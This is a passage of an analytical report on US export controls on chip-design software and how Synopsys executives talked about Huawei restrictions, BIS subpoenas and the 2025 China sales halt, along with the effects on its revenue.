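The evidence is stronger for factory equipment than for software. The association cited a market analysis in which local manufacturers won 47.25 percent of Chinese foundries' machinery tenders between January and August 2023. Chinese suppliers of design tools also have to overcome technical lock-in, which makes customers slow to switch.

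For EDA, the best test would be how the three big suppliers' share of the Chinese market has changed over time. They still had more than 70 percent in 2025, but that figure alone doesn't show whether their share has fallen. Synopsys's China revenue grew through fiscal 2024, so it is unlikely that customers were leaving in large numbers, although the company could have lost share if the market grew faster. Its China revenue fell in fiscal 2025, which may reflect Chinese competition, weaker demand or something else.

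Supporters of tighter controls argue that Washington can cut off Chinese chip designers and leave them with few alternatives, because few companies supply the most capable electronic design automation (EDA) tools and the three largest suppliers all fall under American rules. Disenhof said in 2021 that some members of Congress already regarded EDA as a "choke-point" and thought the administration was doing too little.

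SIA's reasoning gives this view some support. In 2019 SIA accepted that a technology unique to the United States was a "worthy candidate" for unilateral control, and in 2023 it wrote that American companies had an even larger share of critical design tools than of chips and equipment. SEMI's claim of wide foreign availability is probably true of simpler tools, but it is much less convincing for the complete set of software needed to design a leading-edge chip.

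Both sides could be right over different periods, since a control could hold back Chinese chip designers for several years while creating a protected market for Chinese software companies. The Semiconductor Industry Association acknowledged that customers could replace some American technology overnight but would need many years to replace the rest.

Piracy could shorten that period. The working group warned BIS in 2022 that pirated tools keep all their essential capabilities and that their users may ignore export rules. But users of pirated copies would have trouble getting updates and support from the supplier, which matter most for the newest manufacturing processes.

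## What executives said about China, restrictions and licences

Synopsys's executives have mostly discussed export controls when investors asked what the controls would cost the company. After Huawei was added to the Entity List in 2019, and again after the BIS letter of 2025, they explained which sales had stopped and how this affected the forecast, but did not discuss the merits of the policy.

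### Losing Huawei as a customer

BIS put Huawei on the Entity List a week before Synopsys reported its results for the spring quarter of 2019. In the *SNPS Q2 2019 Earnings Call* (2019), Aart de Geus, the company's co-founder and then co-chief executive, told investors that the restrictions "do have an impact" but that he was raising the earnings forecast anyway. Trac Pham, the finance chief, said Synopsys could no longer ship products to Huawei and its affiliates, send them software updates or give them support. It also couldn't book new business with them and had stopped recording revenue from their existing contracts.

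Pham widened the range of the revenue forecast for the fiscal year. The bottom, $3.29 billion, assumed no further revenue from Huawei, and the top, $3.35 billion, allowed for the government lifting the restriction reasonably soon. He agreed with an analyst that the bottom would have gone up without the ban, and he expected Huawei to pay its bills late because Synopsys could not support it. Revenue for the year was $3.361 billion, just above the range, but this total does not show how much came from Huawei.

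Another analyst asked whether Synopsys had withdrawn engineers who worked on site with Huawei. De Geus declined to discuss individual actions. "We just follow exactly the rules set by the government," he said, and those rules barred support. He ended the call by saying the company could not control most of the noise in the market. He emphasized compliance, while Pham focused on lost or delayed revenue.

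The US government tightened its Huawei rules twice in 2020. Synopsys wrote in its annual report for that fiscal year that, after the August change, a company needed a licence to export certain American technology if it knew a customer would use the technology to design or produce something for a listed Huawei affiliate. Synopsys expected no material effect on its business.

### The BIS subpoenas

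In December 2021 Synopsys disclosed that BIS had sent it a subpoena about "transactions with certain Chinese entities". The company said it was complying with all regulations and preparing its response.

In an April 2022 article carried by the Taipei Times, Bloomberg cited unnamed people familiar with the matter who said the investigators were examining allegations that Synopsys, working with affiliates in China, had given chip designs and software to HiSilicon, Huawei's chip-design unit. SMIC was to manufacture the chips. Both Huawei and SMIC were on the Entity List by then.

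Synopsys declined to comment beyond its December disclosure, which claimed compliance four months before the specific allegations appeared and did not address them. BIS would not confirm that it was investigating, but said it makes any enforcement action public after the investigation ends.

Synopsys changed its account of the subpoenas over the next few years, as its annual reports show.

| Fiscal year | Subpoenas | Company's claim of "full compliance" | Effect of export rules on the business |
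|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | One | Made | Not material |
| 2022 | More than one | Made | Not material |
| 2023 | More than one | Made | Not material |
| 2024 | More than one | Removed | Not material |
| 2025 | More than one | Absent | "Not material" removed |

In its fiscal 2023 report, Synopsys still wrote that it was working with BIS on its response and could not predict the outcome. A year later it cut both statements and the compliance claim, and wrote instead that government agencies review certain transactions "from time to time". The company's lawyers may have trimmed the text because the inquiry had gone quiet, or they may have become less comfortable with the compliance claim.

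None of these passages mentions a charge, a settlement or the end of the inquiry. BIS's statement implies that a penalty would have become public, but BIS did not promise to announce dropped cases. The transfers to HiSilicon and SMIC remain allegations.

On 28 July 2025, Cadence agreed to plead guilty to export violations and settled a BIS case over the same conduct, according to Atkinson and Brown. The plea concerned Cadence's conduct and is not evidence about Synopsys.

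### De Geus's advice to the president's science advisers

The month after the Bloomberg report, de Geus gave the opening remarks at a meeting of the president's science advisers. In his slides, *Accelerating US Semiconductor Innovation* (de Geus, 2022), he asked mainly for people and research. He wanted the government to help fund 7,500 master's graduates in semiconductors a year, at a cost of $4.5 billion over five years. He also wanted to exempt foreigners with advanced technical degrees from the cap on green cards.

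The slides do not mention export controls, the Entity List or licences. The closest line is under the heading "Protect US innovation model", where de Geus listed "access to global markets and global talent" as something American policy should support. This could reflect concern about export controls, but it could equally be about foreign trade barriers, and Synopsys has often warned investors that Chinese policy favours Chinese suppliers. Unlike most of what Synopsys's executives told investors, the line is a statement about policy, but it is too general to count as opposition to any particular control.

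BIS issued its broad chip rules in October 2022. In its next forecast, on 30 November, Synopsys (2022) assumed "no further changes" to export controls or the Entity List. Its subsequent annual report said the effect of the current rules was immaterial, but that the company expected more changes. It listed as a business risk that these could prevent customers with international operations from using its products everywhere they operate. Three months earlier, in its comments on the GAAFET software control, the company had asked BIS to read the rule more narrowly.

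Sassine Ghazi succeeded de Geus as chief executive in January 2024. He later said that the company began telling investors during that fiscal year that growth in China was slowing, partly because of the cumulative effect of US restrictions and partly because of the Chinese economy. The company's annual report for the same year still described the export rules as immaterial. The two statements are compatible, since China revenue was still rising and a slowdown in one market need not be material to the whole company. The annual report's description therefore gives little indication of how much the rules were costing Synopsys.

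### From denial to withdrawal, May to July 2025

On 28 May 2025, a few hours before Synopsys's results call, news outlets reported that the US government had told design-software companies to stop selling to China. Ghazi raised the subject before taking questions. "Synopsys has not received a notice from BIS," he said in the *SNPS Q2 2025 Earnings Call* (2025). He kept the full-year revenue forecast at $6.745 billion to $6.805 billion, which he said reflected the company's current understanding of the restrictions.

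Ghazi said revenue in China had already fallen about 28 percent in the first half of the fiscal year, and he now expected a decline for the full year. An analyst reminded him that the company had begun the year expecting China to grow as fast as the rest of the business. Ghazi again blamed both the restrictions and the Chinese economy, without saying how much each had contributed.

One analyst asked whether Synopsys would have heard by now if the Commerce Department were close to a wider ban, since design-software companies often had good foresight of its deliberations. Ghazi replied that the company had sometimes had insight or "a heads up" and sometimes not. His answer, a rare public remark about the company's dealings with regulators, suggests that Synopsys has learned of some rules in advance, but he did not say from whom or whether it had tried to change them.

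Synopsys received a letter from BIS on Thursday 29 May 2025 informing it of new export restrictions related to China. It announced the restrictions, suspended its forecasts for the quarter and the year, and said it was assessing the effect (Synopsys, 2025). Its shares fell more than 10 percent over two days, according to Bloomberg Law's *Synopsys Suspends Guidance After US Notice on Export Curbs* (2025). Cadence, which BIS had also notified, called the requirements "complex" and said it was seeking clarification, but kept its forecast.

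Ghazi's denial appears to conflict with Siemens's statement that the government had informed the industry on 23 May. Schnitger Corporation's *US government tells vendors to stop selling EDA in China* relays that statement from the technology site The Register. However, Siemens may have heard before Synopsys, which said its own letter arrived after the results. A CNBC report carried by NBC DFW said Ghazi had "disputed" the news, but he said only that Synopsys had not received anything, and he declined to speculate about what might follow.

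On 30 May, Synopsys told its staff in China to halt sales and services and take no new orders, according to an internal letter seen by Reuters (*Synopsys halts China sales due to US export restrictions*, Free Malaysia Today, 2025). The company's "initial interpretation" was that the US export rules "broadly prohibit" selling its products and services in China. Synopsys also cut off Chinese customers' access to SolvNetPlus, its online support portal. It declined to comment.

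The restrictions lasted until 2 July, when BIS withdrew the letter with immediate effect. Synopsys (2025) said it was working to restore access to the restricted products and was still assessing the impact. The company did not say in either of its two public statements whether the restrictions were justified.

### What the letter required

According to Schnitger Corporation, BIS imposed the restrictions because it judged the risk too great that design software sold to Chinese companies would serve military purposes or reach military users. The parallel letter to Cadence required a licence for even lightly controlled software when a party to the transaction was in China. If Synopsys's letter had the same terms, the company would have had to stop such sales until BIS granted licences.

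Synopsys applied the restrictions to every customer in China, including employees of global companies at Chinese sites, and to Chinese military users anywhere in the world. It may have applied them this broadly partly out of caution, because it stopped sales before seeking clarification. In early June, Trivium China's *Synopsys halts China sales amid uncertainty over EDA export controls* (2025) still described the exact scope of the restrictions as unclear.

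In 2019 Synopsys also stopped shipments, updates and support, but only for one customer group. It could still sell to the rest of China, and growth elsewhere could make up for the lost sales. In 2025 the company withdrew its forecast.

### Whether the Ansys purchase shaped the message

Throughout the episode Synopsys needed China's approval to buy Ansys. Every other jurisdiction had cleared the deal, and the company was negotiating with China's competition regulator, the State Administration for Market Regulation. On the 28 May call Ghazi described these talks as cooperative and predicted that the deal would close by the end of June. When an analyst asked for a plan B, he said that completing the purchase was the only scenario the company was considering. Another asked what would happen if the regulator did not reply, and Ghazi pointed to the merits of the deal and the state of the negotiations.

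Ghazi had good reason to be careful, because praising the American restrictions could have annoyed the regulator in Beijing and attacking them could have annoyed the agency that would decide on licences. Synopsys announced the Chinese approval after the US withdrew the restrictions on 2 July, and it completed the purchase later that month. The timing is consistent with a link between the two governments' decisions, and Schnitger Corporation had wondered in May whether the software restrictions were a bargaining tool in the trade talks with China. But such a link would not show that Ghazi chose his words to help the deal.

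Ghazi's predecessor was just as reserved in 2019, when no Ansys deal was pending, so the deal cannot be the main reason for the company's restraint. It may have made Ghazi more careful for a few weeks. He spoke more bluntly about the cost of the restrictions in September, after the deal closed, but by then he also had a bad quarter to explain.

### The effect on China sales and the IP business

Synopsys (2025) reported revenue of $1.74 billion for the quarter to July, below its 28 May forecast of $1.755 billion to $1.785 billion, even though Ansys added $77 million. If the May forecast excluded Ansys, revenue without Ansys was about $90 million below the bottom of the range.

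Ghazi attributed the shortfall mainly to the IP business, where expected deals did not materialise. He told investors on 9 September that "new export restrictions disrupted design starts in China", adding to existing weakness there. DIGITIMES reported that he said the restrictions had made customers hesitate over long-term investments. It said the restrictions lasted six weeks, although Synopsys's own letter was in force for just under five.

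Revenue from IP fell 8 percent from a year earlier, after growing 21 percent in the previous quarter. *Synopsys sinks 20% as IP drag drives Q3 miss, soft guide* (2025) lists two causes besides the letter: lower-than-expected fees at a large customer and the company's own decisions about where to put its resources. The 8 percent fall therefore doesn't show how much the letter cost Synopsys. Neither do the job cuts of about 10 percent that TrendForce's *Synopsys Reportedly to Cut 10% Staff by FY26* (2025) described the next day.

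The damage probably showed up in IP first because of how Synopsys records revenue. Shelagh Glaser, the finance chief, said in May that the company tends to record IP revenue upfront. If a Chinese customer postpones a new chip, Synopsys loses that revenue in the same quarter. Much of its EDA revenue comes from multi-year agreements, so a halt of a few weeks has less effect on the quarterly total.

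Synopsys's China revenue after April was less than 10 percent below the same months of 2024, compared with a 28 percent fall in the first half. Including Ansys's Chinese sales makes the later fall look slightly milder, but the letter's visible effect on China revenue was still small. Any lasting harm would come from projects that customers cancelled or took to other suppliers, and would take longer to appear.

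In December, Synopsys (2025) reported adjusted earnings of $12.91 a share for the year, well below the $15.11 to $15.19 it had forecast in May. The gap is a poor measure of the cost of the restrictions, because the company had more shares after buying Ansys. Adjusted net income rose from $2.058 billion to $2.138 billion.

In that year's annual report, Synopsys no longer called the effect of export rules immaterial or described China as a source of a growing percentage of its revenue. It disclosed that stricter customer screening had lengthened some transactions, and warned that trade restrictions might encourage customers to find or develop substitutes that the rules do not cover. Trade associations use the same point about substitutes to argue against unilateral controls, but Synopsys presented it to investors as a business risk.

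In October 2025, between the September call and this report, the Trump administration threatened new export controls on software. Synopsys did not mention the threat in the report's passage on export rules, but it added "new or expanded license requirements" to the changes that could delay or prevent sales abroad. That phrase would cover both the threatened controls and a repeat of the May letter.

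### Caution or acceptance?

The executives' restraint could mean that Synopsys accepted the controls. Its China revenue grew under them until 2024, and it told investors year after year that their effect was immaterial. De Geus raised the earnings forecast within days of Synopsys losing Huawei's business. Synopsys may have seen no reason to object when it was losing so little, and it may also have agreed that some Chinese customers were a security risk.

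Legal and commercial caution, however, explains more of the evidence. Following the rules is a legal duty, so de Geus would have had to give the same answer in 2019 whatever he thought of Huawei's listing. Executives of a listed company also have good reason not to speculate publicly about rules the government has yet to issue. Synopsys depends on BIS for licences, has had to answer its subpoenas, and still wants Chinese customers to sign multi-year contracts, so it has reason to keep quiet even about a policy it dislikes.

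Synopsys also asked for a narrower GAAFET control, which suggests that it did not simply accept restrictions and would contest a rule when it had a formal channel. It could still have accepted the rule's purpose while objecting to its reach. It could also have tolerated losing a single listed customer while strongly opposing a licence requirement for a whole country. Ghazi described disrupted designs and hesitant customers under the 2025 restrictions, which clearly hurt the business, but he did not say whether he thought the security benefit justified the harm.
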